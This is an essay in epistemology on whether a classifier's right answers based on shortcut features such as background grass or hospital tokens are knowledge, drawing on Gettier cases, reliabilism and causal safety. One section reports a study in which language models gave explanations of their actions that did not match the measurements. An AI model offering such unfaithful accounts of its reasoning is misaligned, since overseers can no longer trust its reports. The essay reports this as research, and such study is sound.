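Chance can produce a perfect correlation in a small sample. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on ten photographs, each with 10,000 irrelevant features, such as whether a certain pixel is dark. Each feature is present or absent as if by the toss of a coin. The probability that a given feature matches the labels in all ten photographs is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of the 10,000 features should match perfectly. A classifier that learned to rely on one of them would be right about half the time on new photographs. When it was right,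 the feature would match the animal only by coincidence, as with the stopped clock.

But a rule like this is hardly a shortcut, because a shortcut works on data like the training data. This rule would fail a test on photographs the developer had set aside, unless there were very few of them. It's also unreliable, so a reliabilist would say its outputs aren't justified, and a Gettier case requires a justified belief. The comparison with a coincidence therefore fits best where there is no working shortcut and, for a reliabilist, no Gettier case.

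The metal token on the chest X-rays is different. Suppose a city hospital and a village clinic pool their scans. Pneumonia appears in 80% of the hospital's scans and 10% of the clinic's, and only the hospital puts a token on its scans. A rule that outputs "pneumonia" whenever a scan has a token will be right for 80% of the hospital's patients. Its success there is no accident as long as the hospital keeps its token and its mix of patients. But if a second clinic with a 10% pneumonia rate starts using the same token, the rule will output "pneumonia" for all of that clinic's patients and be right for only 10% of them, by coincidence.

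The correlation in the Covid detector is more artificial. As Vandenburgh describes it, the developers took scans without Covid from a US National Institutes of Health collection and scans with Covid from a collection on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The space above the patients' shoulders differed between the two collections, so it helped to separate scans with Covid from those without. On further scans from the same collections, a right answer based on that space would not be a coincidence, because the way the developers assembled the data explains it. In an ordinary hospital, there is no reason for patients with Covid to be positioned differently from other patients, so a right answer based on the space alone would be a coincidence. For cues that come from data collection, then, the comparison with the farmer holds in some places but not in others.

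The intervening-luck reading fits worst when the correlation has a stable cause. Farmers keep cows on grass because cows graze. When the classifier correctly identifies a cow in a pasture, the cow and the grass appear together for that reason, which will also hold in the next pasture, so its success doesn't involve one piece of luck correcting for another.

A defender of the Gettier reading can reply that a dependable connection isn't enough for knowledge. Vandenburgh discusses a broken thermometer that always gives the right temperature because a hidden agent adjusts the temperature to match the reading. Someone who reads it doesn't know the temperature, although the agreement is no accident. In a similar example from Church, a museum visitor sees what looks like a spring in a box but is a mirror image of a real spring elsewhere in the same box. With the mirrors arranged this way, the image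 could not be there without the real spring, yet the visitor does not seem to know that there is a spring in the box.

These examples show that we can't defend the grass rule just by saying that grass is a reliable sign of cows. But in both examples, the believer is lucky that an odd arrangement exists at all. Most broken thermometers have no helpful agent behind them, and with other mirrors the same image could have come from a spring outside the box. Grass, by contrast, is a good sign of cows for the ordinary reason that cows graze, and the classifier learned the rule from many examples of grazing. If its correct answers about cows on grass still aren't knowledge, the reason must be something other than coincidence.

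### The bus company and the rare disease

Vandenburgh offers another explanation. He first compares the Covid detector to the stopped clock, but then distinguishes them. Reading clocks is a good way to tell the time, and the person who sees the stopped clock is unlucky that this one is broken, so the bad luck lies outside the method. When a detector relies on the wrong feature, nothing outside it needs to go wrong, because "the dependence on luck is part of the belief-forming process". He therefore thinks such cases may be more like beliefs that rest on statistics alone.

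His main example is the Blue Bus case, which philosophers of law have discussed since the 1980s. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the city's buses. If each company's share of crashes matches its share of buses, someone who always blamed the Blue Bus Company would be right 80% of the time. Yet it seems nobody could know from this figure alone that a Blue Bus caused this crash, since the figure would be the same if another company's bus had caused it.

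This comparison avoids the main problem with the stopped clock. When the Blue Bus Company did cause the crash, it is no surprise that the belief is true, but the belief is still not knowledge. The same can be said of the classifier's answer about a cow on grass. The 80% figure is not a good enough reason to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company. A common explanation is that we need knowledge before we may end an inquiry or act on its result. Vandenburgh argues that a model's output likewise should not end an inquiry unless its users can know it is correct.

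He adds an example in which accuracy is high almost entirely because the disease is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A program that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time without analyzing any scans. A program that reports the disease in ten patients picked at random, and outputs "healthy" for the rest, is still right about 97% of the time, though only about 2% of its positive reports are correct. When a disease is this rare, any model that rarely reports it will be highly accurate, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill.

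Half of the animals in the grass rule's home distribution are cows, so someone who ignored the photographs would be right only half the time, while the rule is right 95% of the time. Grass carries information about the particular photograph, whereas the bus company's share of the traffic is the same for every crash. One might conclude that the grass is evidence about this animal and that the comparison with the Blue Bus case fails.

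But a fact about the individual can also be merely statistical evidence. In an example by Lara Buchak, which Vandenburgh adapts, your phone disappears while you are out of the room, and only Jake and Barbara could have taken it. Suppose men commit nine in ten phone thefts. Jake's sex is a fact about Jake, but you can't know from it that he is the thief, even if he is. So for the grass to give knowledge, it must have the right kind of connection with the cow, beyond being in the photograph.

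### Causal safety

In his paper on causal safety (2023), Vandenburgh tries to say what the right kind of connection is. He thinks ordinary safety gives the wrong verdict in some cases because it depends only on how close an error is. Suppose the land around the farmer's field is so inhospitable that the hidden sheep could not have strayed there. The farmer's belief is then safe, because there is a sheep in the field in all close worlds. But he still doesn't know there is a sheep in the field, since he is looking at a dog. Similarly, in the bus example, if no other company's buses ran near the crash, the belief that a Blue Bus caused it is safe, even if the believer has no idea where the buses run.

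Vandenburgh therefore replaces the closeness of possible worlds with a model of causes. For the belief about the sheep, the model has four variables, each either true or false:

- S: there is a sheep.
- A: there appears to be a sheep.
- U: something other than a sheep causes the appearance, such as a dog.
- V: something prevents a sheep from being seen, such as a hill.

The variables follow the rule A = (S and not V) or U. That is, there appears to be a sheep if there is one and nothing hides it, or if something else causes the appearance. The error terms U and V represent the ways the normal causal connection can fail.

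A belief is causally safe if it is true in every relevant alternative in which the believer has the same evidence. We may leave out an alternative only if it contains an error that is absent from the actual situation and whose probability, given the evidence, is no greater than the threshold π. In the farmer's case, U is true because of the dog, so we have to consider the alternative in which the dog is there and the sheep is not. His belief is false in that alternative, so it is not causally safe, even if the sheep is firmly stuck in the field. In Henry's case, no error has occurred, but the façades make one likely.

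The condition is also more lenient than ordinary safety in some cases. In an example by Kelp, a lazy enemy sets a clock to 8:22 unless it really is 8:22, in which case he leaves it alone. Someone who reads the clock at 8:22 seems to know the time, because the clock is working normally. Ordinary safety implies that the person doesn't know, since the enemy could easily have interfered. Vandenburgh can allow knowledge because the enemy didn't interfere and such interference is rare among clocks in general.

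However, this leniency covers only failures in a causal connection between the fact and the evidence. If there is no such connection, every possibility that fits the evidence stays relevant, however improbable. The odds of a lottery have no causal connection with which number wins, so even a one-in-a-million chance of winning prevents someone from knowing that their ticket will lose. Likewise, even if the bus company ran 99.9% of the buses, the possibility that another company caused the crash would remain relevant.

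An eyewitness differs because the crash causes the testimony. Vandenburgh says that an eyewitness who is about 80% accurate can therefore give us knowledge that the 80% statistic can't. That is hard to accept at this level of accuracy, because the threshold π would have to be above 20% for us to ignore the witness's errors, and then Henry could know that he sees a barn in a district where one in five of the apparent barns is a façade. The contrast is more convincing if the witness is right 99.9% of the time and the company runs 99.9% of the buses.

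### Does the pasture cause the cow?

The verdict on the grass rule depends on which causal model we use. Vandenburgh doesn't work through a shortcut in his paper on causal safety, but in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* he suggests treating a photograph as an animal combined with an independently chosen background. In that model, grass has no causal connection with the animal, so the possibility of a camel is always relevant and the answer "cow" is never causally safe, even if only one camel in a million stands on grass.

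In a note, he concedes that animals and backgrounds are not actually independent. We could instead treat the pasture as a cause of the cow's presence, since farmers put cows where there is grass. Causal safety allows a cause to count as evidence for its effect. For instance, I can know that I will be in Paris because I have bought a plane ticket to Paris. In this model, a camel on grass is a failure of the normal connection, and its probability given the grass is about 5%. If π is 10%, we can ignore that failure, and the classifier's correct answer at home is causally safe.

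Vandenburgh gives two possible reasons for using the model with independent backgrounds. One is that we can change the animal and the background separately. But we can also change smoke and fire separately, by producing smoke without a fire or removing a fire's smoke with a fan, and smoke is still good causal evidence of fire. The other is that the relationship between animal and background is heavily confounded by factors that influence both, such as climate, which affects where grass grows and which animals people keep.

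He uses a related idea to explain the stolen phone. In his model, being a man influences personal and social factors, such as a lack of self-control, that lead to theft. But poverty, family problems and many other things influence those factors too. So even if nine in ten thieves are men, something other than being a man quite likely explains a given theft. We then have to consider the possibility that Barbara took the phone for reasons unrelated to being a man. If grass has as little to do with the presence of a cow as Jake's sex does with the theft, the classifier's answer fails in the same way.

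A common cause does not always prevent evidence from giving knowledge. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a host's plan to hold a party at his house causes a friend to tell a guest about it and also causes the party to take place there. The guest can know where the party will be, although the friend's words do not cause its location. If farming connects grass with cows as dependably as the plan connects the friend's words with the party's location, then causal safety doesn't rule out knowledge based on grass.

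The other two sources of correlation are clearer cases. A pixel that matched the labels by chance has no causal connection with the animals. The space above a patient's shoulders has no causal connection with Covid in an ordinary hospital, however the two collections of scans differed. Answers based on these cues alone are not causally safe.

### What a birdwatcher does with habitat

Vandenburgh's example of gulls and warblers raises the same problem in a more familiar setting, because birdwatchers also use habitat. Someone who sees a pale bird far out at sea has good reason to think of gulls before warblers. If habitat is legitimate evidence for her, it is unclear why it would not be for the classifier.

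One reply is that she weighs the habitat against what she can see of the bird. Suppose gulls outnumber warblers 19 to 1 over a stretch of water, so before she looks closely, the odds are 19 to 1 that a bird there is a gull. Then she notices a thin bill and yellow feathers. If these features are 1,000 times as likely in a warbler as in a gull, the odds become 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, that it is a warbler. The habitat makes her a little less confident than she would be in a wood, but she still concludes that the bird is a warbler. A classifier that uses only the water will label it a gull however clear the photograph is.

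This reply doesn't help when the bird is only a speck. The birdwatcher then has only the habitat to go on, and if she says "gull", she will be right 95% of the time, like the classifier. But she would probably say that it is most likely a gull, not that she knows it is one. So habitat can be good evidence without being enough for knowledge, as the Blue Bus comparison implies.

The matter is less clear when the odds are extreme. Someone who hears a large animal behind a hedge on an English dairy farm would ordinarily say she knows it isn't a camel, although her only evidence is the location. Anyone who holds that such evidence can never give knowledge has to say that she doesn't know this. Anyone who accepts that she does know must explain why she can't also know that her lottery ticket has lost, when the odds may be just as good. This old puzzle about human knowledge also applies to the grass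 rule.

### Right actions with wrong explanations

Language models seem to offer a more direct way to check whether a right answer rests on the wrong thing, because they can explain what they do. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori compared how often a model's actions worked with how often its explanations were right. He ran the experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and repeated them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model saw measurements, suggested what was limiting performance, chose a change and received the result.

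In one task, the model's job was to make ten small benchmark programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. It received only rough indicators of what the processor was doing, such as how often data was missing from the cache, a fast memory. In the other task, it adjusted the training settings of a small image classifier, choosing among 24 possible changes, and received direct information about how the training was going.

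| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler optimisation | 72% | 41% | +31 |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 |

In one of the compiler experiments, the model predicted that processing several numbers at once would reduce the number of cache misses. The program became slightly faster, by at most 1.27%, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. Chacón Sartori calls this success "veridically lucky", meaning what Pritchard calls veritic luck, because the action was right but not for the reason the model gave.

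The figures call for some caution. Chacón Sartori estimates that individual percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points. He also reports a side experiment on the compiler task that varied how many past rounds the model could see. In that experiment, the average rate of successful actions never exceeded 33.3%, compared with 72% in the main result.

Even if the figures are right, a wrong explanation doesn't show that the action rested on a shortcut. The farmer's luck comes from the basis of his belief. In the compiler experiment, we know that the explanation had nothing to do with the speed-up, but we don't know that the model based its action on that explanation. It may have chosen the instruction because its training data contained many programs that the instruction had sped up. Chacón Sartori suggests something like this when he writes that actions succeed because "priors encode genuine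 heuristics". If so, the action may have succeeded because of a sound rule of thumb, and calling it lucky seems wrong.

People often explain their successful actions badly too. Chacón Sartori mentions psychological research in which people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item over another. He also discusses a craftsman who reliably knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. He thinks language models are the reverse, since they always have an explanation but their actions don't rest on it. He may be right about the explanations, but the actions could still rest on something as dependable as the craftsman's experience.

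He counted an explanation as right if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted. As he acknowledges, a correct explanation could fail this test if the effect was too small to measure, and a wrong one could pass if the measurement changed for another reason. Even a correct explanation would not rule out a shortcut. A model could label a photograph "cow" because of the grass and then output an explanation that correctly mentions the animal's udder.

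## The objection that shortcut answers lack justification

The comparisons with Henry and the farmer both assume that luck is the only thing wrong with the classifier's answer. Henry has good eyes and a clear view of the barn, and the farmer has good reason to think he sees a sheep. Zagzebski's recipe likewise starts from a belief that is justified enough for knowledge.

The card player who named the jack of hearts was lucky too, but we can explain why he didn't know without a theory of luck, because he had no good ground for his belief. If the cow classifier's right answers are like his, they are not Gettier cases of either kind, and it makes no difference whether they look more like the barn case or the sheep case. We therefore need to ask first whether those answers are justified.

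The only argument for calling the answer "cow" justified is that the classifier is 95% accurate on images like those it was trained on. A critic might object that the classifier can't give reasons for its answer, that it is unreliable at the task its developers built it for, or that it is right without being competent at that task. Most arguments for these objections come from philosophers writing about people, not classifiers.

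### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour invented a clairvoyant named Norman as a counterexample to reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Norman's clairvoyance is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day he comes to believe, correctly and without any accompanying image, that the President is in New York City. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, but BonJour thinks it is obviously unjustified.

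Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp (1990) is a similar case. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He has no idea where these beliefs come from and never checks them. Lehrer thinks Truetemp doesn't know the temperature.

Like both men, the cow classifier is usually right but can't cite anything in support of its answers. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, grant that machine learning algorithms lack reasons, strictly speaking, for their outputs.

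But this objection also applies to classifiers that don't use shortcuts. A classifier that responds to the animal's build, horns and udder, as the developers wanted, couldn't give reasons for its answers either. If missing reasons are a defect in the answers based on grass, they are a defect in these answers too, so the objection doesn't explain what is wrong with shortcuts in particular.

The objection also threatens a good deal of human knowledge. Smart and colleagues retell an example by Richard Feldman in which a novice and an expert birdwatcher both identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert matches the bird against a large store of memories. If asked how she did it, the expert might only be able to say that she knows her birds, but she still seems justified. Smart and colleagues think the same of a well-trained bird classifier. Olsson, in a guide to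 the literature on reliabilism, counts the theory's treatment of children and certain artificial devices among its merits. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case depends on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to be a rational and responsible believer.

Some reliabilists accept the verdict on Norman and try to explain it, and one of their explanations might also distinguish the two classifiers. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, based on what they have seen work. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's bad list, so they call Norman unjustified even after hearing that he is never wrong. Looking at an animal is on everyone's good list, while judging it by its surroundings is a little like jumping to conclusions, which is on the bad list.

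This may well be why shortcuts seem like cheating. But Goldman's lists explain when people call a belief justified, and people wouldn't call Norman's beliefs justified however well his power worked. So their unwillingness to call beliefs based on the grass rule justified is weak evidence that the rule can't justify anything. People's lists of good methods also include indirect ones, such as inferring a fire from smoke.

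Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief that doesn't come from inference is justified only if the system that produced it developed through learning combined with innate constraints, and the believer cannot introspect that system's workings as a train of reasoning. Norman's belief fails this condition if he got his power from, for example, radioactive waste. A trained network has at least learned its rule within limits imposed by its design, but this is true whether it learned to recognize grass or cows.

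*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) concludes that these replies fail and appeals to higher-order defeat, roughly the idea that Norman has reason to doubt how he formed his belief. This seems to better explain what is wrong with Norman's belief. But the explanation applies only to a believer who could have such doubts, and with a classifier the obvious candidate is the person using it.

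### Reliable at which task?

Developers built the cow classifier to recognise cows, and not every cow stands in a pasture. The classifier may perform poorly across all the photographs that people might want to sort. A critic can say that a method that is bad at its task doesn't justify any of its answers, even for the kinds of photographs it classifies reliably.

A reliabilist can answer that justification depends on how often a process yields true beliefs where it is used, not on what its developers hoped for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the required share of true beliefs is vague, but it should be well above 50% and need not be 100%. In its original setting, the classifier reaches 95%.

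Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which are in much the same position. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. Crude oil polarises light far more strongly, so they land in pools of it and get stuck. It would be strange to call a dragonfly's method of finding water unreliable at a clean pond because there is oil in another country. Smart and colleagues conclude that we should restrict the domains in which we treat models as reliable, and keep checking that each model still fits the population it serves.

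Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a version of reliabilism made for algorithms, which he calls computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment. It had some success in the United States, though Durán notes reports that many claims for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. (Disagreeing with local doctors is not the same as being wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a drop in measured accuracy would be.)

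The reply is weaker if reliability is a tendency rather than a record. Durán prefers the tendency view and follows William Alston, for whom a reliable instrument would usually do well over an appropriate range of cases "if and when they occur". Camels on lawns can then count against the grass rule even if it is never applied to one, provided they belong to the appropriate range, but choosing that range is a separate problem. Christensen (2007) examines a proposal that limits it to normal conditions, meaning those that are typical where the method applies and that its users naturally take for granted. He worries that this still sets the standard too high, because a reliable method would have to avoid false beliefs whenever conditions were normal. The grass rule fails that standard, and nearly every other classifier would too.

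Suppose the reliabilist is right to count only the conditions of use. The classifier's answers are then justified in its usual setting, but they may not be at the zoo that keeps its camels on lawns. If half of the zoo's animals are cows, the classifier labels every animal there "cow" and is right 50% of the time, which is not enough for justification. Its right answers at the zoo then resemble the card player's guess, not Henry's belief. This is a problem for the fake-barn reading, because the comparison with Henry worked best at the zoo.

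The fake-barn reading can still be defended if the classifier is rarely used at the zoo. If nine photographs in ten come from home and one from the zoo, the classifier is right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of the time. Someone who assesses the process over all its uses can then call even the answers at the zoo justified and blame the surroundings if they fall short of knowledge, as with Henry, whose eyes work almost everywhere. If half of the photographs come from the zoo, the classifier is right only 72.5% of the time, and the comparison with Henry is much harder to defend.

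Reliabilists can also answer the objection with an idea they developed for a different puzzle. In that puzzle, a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but nearly everything they believe is false. They seem as justified as we are, although their way of forming beliefs is unreliable in their world. Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña reply that the process is reliable relative to our world and unreliable relative to theirs, so "justified" has two senses. One could likewise say that an answer at the zoo is justified relative to home. In that sense, the answer is justified and true but still not knowledge, as the fake-barn reading requires.

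### Temp and the helpful world

A critic may grant that the grass rule is reliable in its usual setting but say that its success has little to do with being good at recognising cows. Pritchard (2012) gives the general idea behind this complaint in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*. He calls his theory "modest" because it doesn't take excluding luck to be enough for knowledge.

His case of Temp shows what else might be missing. Temp (unrelated to Lehrer's Truetemp) relies on a broken thermometer like the one Vandenburgh discusses. Its reading fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match it, so Temp is always right and couldn't easily have been wrong.

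Temp still doesn't seem to know the temperature. Pritchard's explanation is that Temp's beliefs should follow the temperature, but the temperature follows his beliefs instead. The helper deserves the credit for Temp's being right.

The cow classifier also needs outside support to be right, because it relies on farmers keeping cows on grass. If they stopped, its success would end, just as Temp's would if the helper went home. So perhaps the farmers deserve the credit for its right answers.

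But the helper adjusts the room to match the thermometer, whereas nobody adjusts the pasture to match the classifier. The cow was on the grass before the classifier received the photograph. If the photograph showed a desert instead, the classifier would change its output, usually correctly. Without the helper, Temp's thermometer would show the same random number in a hot room as in a cold one. Training makes the difference larger, because the learning algorithm adjusted the classifier's rule until its outputs fitted the photographs, which is the right direction of adjustment.

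A closer parallel to Temp would be a model whose users make its predictions come true. Suppose a model predicts which patients will stay in hospital for more than a week, and the staff plan every discharge around the prediction. The model could then score very well even if it had learned nothing about patients. Vandenburgh mentions research on people who change their behaviour because of how an algorithm works, though he is concerned with cases where this makes the algorithm less accurate.

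Durán discusses a real system that falls somewhere between Temp and the pasture. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia, and it rated those with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but physicians still saw the model as unreliable because they expected it to predict how patients would do with the same baseline of care, and the asthmatic patients had received different care. Hospital staff were keeping the prediction true, a bit like Temp's helper, but they were responding to the asthma rather than the prediction. If they had trusted the prediction and treated these patients like everyone else, they would have withdrawn the care that made it true.

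The comparison with Temp is loose, but the complaint about competence has some merit. A student who takes a multiple-choice physics exam without having studied might notice that the examiner writes the correct options out more fully than the others, always pick the longest one, and get 80% right. She succeeds because she is competent at spotting the longest option, but she isn't competent at physics. Similarly, the grass rule is competent only at recognising grass.

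Whether this rules out knowledge depends on how much of the success the ability must explain. Hudson (2014), in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, describes a strong condition, on which a person must be right because of their ability, and a weak one, on which being right need only be a product of it. Pritchard prefers the weak condition. Kelp has objected that it commits Pritchard to the wrong verdict on Temp, who does read the thermometer well. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, also argues that Pritchard's theory doesn't secure the direction of fit for which he introduced the ability condition. If Temp meets the weak condition, the grass rule probably does too. The strong condition might exclude the grass rule, since the farmers explain at least as much of its success as the rule does.

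Even the strong condition doesn't imply that the answer "cow" is unjustified. The student has quite a good reason to think that the longest option is correct, though she can't claim to know the physics. The farmer who sees the dog also has a justified belief whose truth doesn't come from his ability. So a critic who complains about competence hasn't found a defect that comes before luck, and the complaint is close to the intervening-luck reading.

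A defender of the grass rule can also appeal to an example that Pritchard takes from Sosa. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and moments later believes it is in the basement. He knows that the chute is well maintained and has never failed. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Pritchard still counts Ernie's belief as knowledge, because otherwise we would know very little by induction. So the classifier doesn't necessarily lack knowledge just because it would still output "cow" if the cow were removed.

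However, the chute has a perfect record, while the grass rule is wrong about one pasture animal in twenty. Dropping the bag also causes it to be in the basement, but it's debatable whether the grass causes the cow to be there. Finally, Ernie knows about the chute's record, whereas the classifier has no information about its own, though its user may.

### The doctor who trusts the model

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, explicitly assess the beliefs of human users and treat the model's outputs as a possible source of justification for them. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, takes the same view of phone apps. An app has no beliefs in the ordinary sense and can't intend to tell anyone anything, so relying on it is more like reading a thermometer than taking someone's word.

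Whether a right answer is justified can depend on whether we assess it as an output or as somebody's belief. Suppose developers test the rule that outputs "pneumonia" for every scan with the city hospital's metal token on it. They use 500 scans from the hospital, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and 500 from the village clinic, where 10% do. The rule is right about 400 of the hospital's patients and 450 of the clinic's, or 85% overall.

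A doctor at the hospital reads this test result and assumes, as almost anyone would, that the model looks for signs of disease in the lungs. She runs the model on her first patient's scan, it outputs "pneumonia", and she believes it. The patient does have pneumonia, so her belief is true, and she had good published evidence for trusting the model. But all her hospital's scans carry the token, so the output would have been the same for a patient with healthy lungs.

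Gettier's first case has the same structure. Smith inferred a true conclusion from the false belief that Jones would get the job, and the doctor infers hers from the false belief that the model has found something in the lungs. Her conclusion is justified and true, but she doesn't know it. This doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs or whether its outputs are justified, so the Gettier comparison holds for her even if every objection about the classifier succeeds.

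However, this depends on what she assumes. Another doctor might have no opinion about how the model works and rely only on the fact that 80% of its "pneumonia" outputs have been correct, which is not a false assumption. His position is closer to that of someone who blames the Blue Bus Company because it runs 80% of the buses, and it would be better for him to say that the patient probably has pneumonia. A third doctor who had heard about the token would ignore the output.

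A user can also end up in Henry's position. If the model does respond to the lungs but the ward is full of patients with SARS, the doctor's assumption about how it works is true, and the risk of error comes from the other patients. Pritchard, in *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat*, distinguishes two kinds of information that take away a person's claim to know. One kind reveals a serious risk of error, as news about the SARS patients would. The other reveals that the person's success, even if it is safe, isn't properly connected to their ability. News about the token might do this even in a hospital where the model was unlikely to be wrong.

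Grindrod gives a fuller account of what a user needs. He argues that beliefs people form from an algorithm's outputs can be reliable and safe, and that some of them would change if the facts did. One of his examples is Google Maps, which estimates traffic from the movements of phones. He thinks a user's belief that a certain road is jammed can be safe, because a false report would require many phones moving along the road as they do in a jam, but few cars. In a sense this system relies on a cue, because it measures traffic indirectly through phones. But it doesn't have the fault of the grass rule, because a traffic jam slows down the phones in it, while a cow does nothing to produce the pasture.

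Grindrod also holds that users need a positive reason to trust an algorithm. He imagines that an app appears on Bertrand's phone and reports whether readers enjoyed his journal articles. Since nothing indicates who made the app or how it works, Bertrand isn't justified in believing it, even if it happens to be accurate. A user can get a reason to trust an app from past experience with it, from someone trustworthy, or from knowing that a competent company designed it to be accurate.

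Bertrand has no reason to think his app is reliable, just as Norman has no reason to think his clairvoyance is. Learning the app's track record removes this defect, regardless of which features the app responds to. A doctor with a good test report has the kind of reason that Grindrod requires, even if her belief rests on a shortcut.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the reliability that matters for justification belongs to the user and the system together. They describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as beyond doubt, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also think that the required level of reliability rises with the moral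 stakes. If they are right, whether a shortcut's outputs are justified depends on the user and the moral stakes. For example, a radiologist who checks every "pneumonia" label against the scan may form her beliefs reliably even if the model she uses relies on the token.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The doctor's justification came from a test score. Durán thinks a test score alone can't justify belief in an algorithm's outputs, and his main example looks very much like a shortcut. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. They reported a score of 0.954, which Durán treats as about 95% accuracy. The score is actually the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

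Wu and Zhang tried to rule out that the network had memorised the photographs by assigning the labels at random and training it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%. This is a reasonable test for memorisation, but it can't detect a shortcut. If the photographs of criminals had shared some irrelevant feature, such as the lighting, shuffling the labels would have removed the correlation between that feature and the labels, and accuracy would still have fallen.

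Durán's own criticism is that the network has no connection with what anyone knows about crime. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang used no psychology, sociology or legal theory. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". For an algorithm to count as reliable, he wants three sorts of indicator:

- good technical performance, such as high accuracy and tolerance to a change of domain
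- a basis in scientific knowledge and the expertise of people in the field
- acceptance by a scientific community that has debated and tested the results

His favourable example is BenevolentAI, which used models of how diseases, genes and drugs interact to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid. Researchers then argued in public about which patients the drug might harm.

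These indicators would probably catch many shortcuts. Expert knowledge of lungs, for example, is a good reason to distrust a model that relies on a metal token. But it's unclear what the indicators add to justification if Durán remains a reliabilist. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the face classifier did that, it would count as reliable even with no connection to criminology. Durán could say that the indicators are evidence that an algorithm's accuracy will last, in which case they matter to the user's reasons and not to the output itself. Or he could make them a further requirement, but then computational reliabilism would be more than reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt read an earlier version of the theory as this sort of hybrid, which requires both that a process is reliable and that its users can say why they think so.

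Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that accuracy is enough for a different reason. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 judgments in 1,000 right and a medical AI gets 990 right, and the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. A reliabilist who considers only the number of correct judgments has to say the AI's verdict is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the kind of errors also matters. They borrow an example from Paul Humphreys in which a man named Roger is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, we would start to doubt that his other beliefs about cubes were justified.

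They call this kind of mistake a *strange error*. It results from a change in the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and it seems radically wrong to them. A conflict case often meets the first condition, since people think the lawn is irrelevant to whether an animal is a camel. Whether it meets the second depends on the available labels. Calling a camel a cow is not very strange. But the grass rule would also output "cow" for a photo of an empty lawn, which would be as odd as Roger's hippopotamus.

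An error on one input doesn't have to threaten an answer to another, as Goldman's dachshund showed, but a strange error can give us reason to doubt the right answers by revealing how the model reached them. A user who sees the model label an empty lawn "cow" learns that the animal may have had no influence on the earlier answers either. She then loses her reason for thinking that the model recognises cows, even if its accuracy hardly changes.

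Humphreys proposes that a model should count as reliable only if none of its errors exceeds a certain degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no finite set of tests can establish this, and that the requirement might force people to discard accurate models for less accurate ones with more familiar errors. The requirement also wouldn't identify shortcuts very well, because a grass rule would pass if it only ever received photographs of cows and camels.

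Vandenburgh disagrees with Rathkopf and Heinrichs about why strange errors matter. He says in a note that mistaking a façade for a barn is also a strange error if you consider what each is made of. In his view, strange errors matter because of how likely a user is to encounter one.

### Does trust require knowledge?

Vandenburgh grants that a reliable model can justify its users' beliefs, even if it relies on the wrong features. He thinks this shows that justification is too low a standard for trust. He takes trusting a model to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. He adopts the view that we should believe only what we know, and concludes that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

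He would hold people to the same standard. Someone who says what they know 90% of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10% is fairly reliable, but we shouldn't simply believe them. We also shouldn't trust someone who assumes that anyone with a given job belongs to the group that most often does it.

The weak point in Vandenburgh's argument is the claim that belief requires knowledge, which many philosophers reject. A doctor can also use a model without trusting it in this sense. If she treats the model's output, "pneumonia", as one piece of evidence and orders a further test, she doesn't need to know that the output is correct. Vandenburgh's argument applies to a doctor who accepts the output without checking further.

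Smart and colleagues think reliability is enough to justify believing a model's outputs, and that calls for explanation are probably misplaced if the only worry is epistemic. But when an output affects someone's life, they also require moral justification, which means that the person can challenge the decision and hold somebody accountable for it. A model may accurately predict how many of 10,000 prisoners police will arrest again. A prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of the model can't present it with new circumstances, and it can't explain why he in particular should be expected to reoffend.

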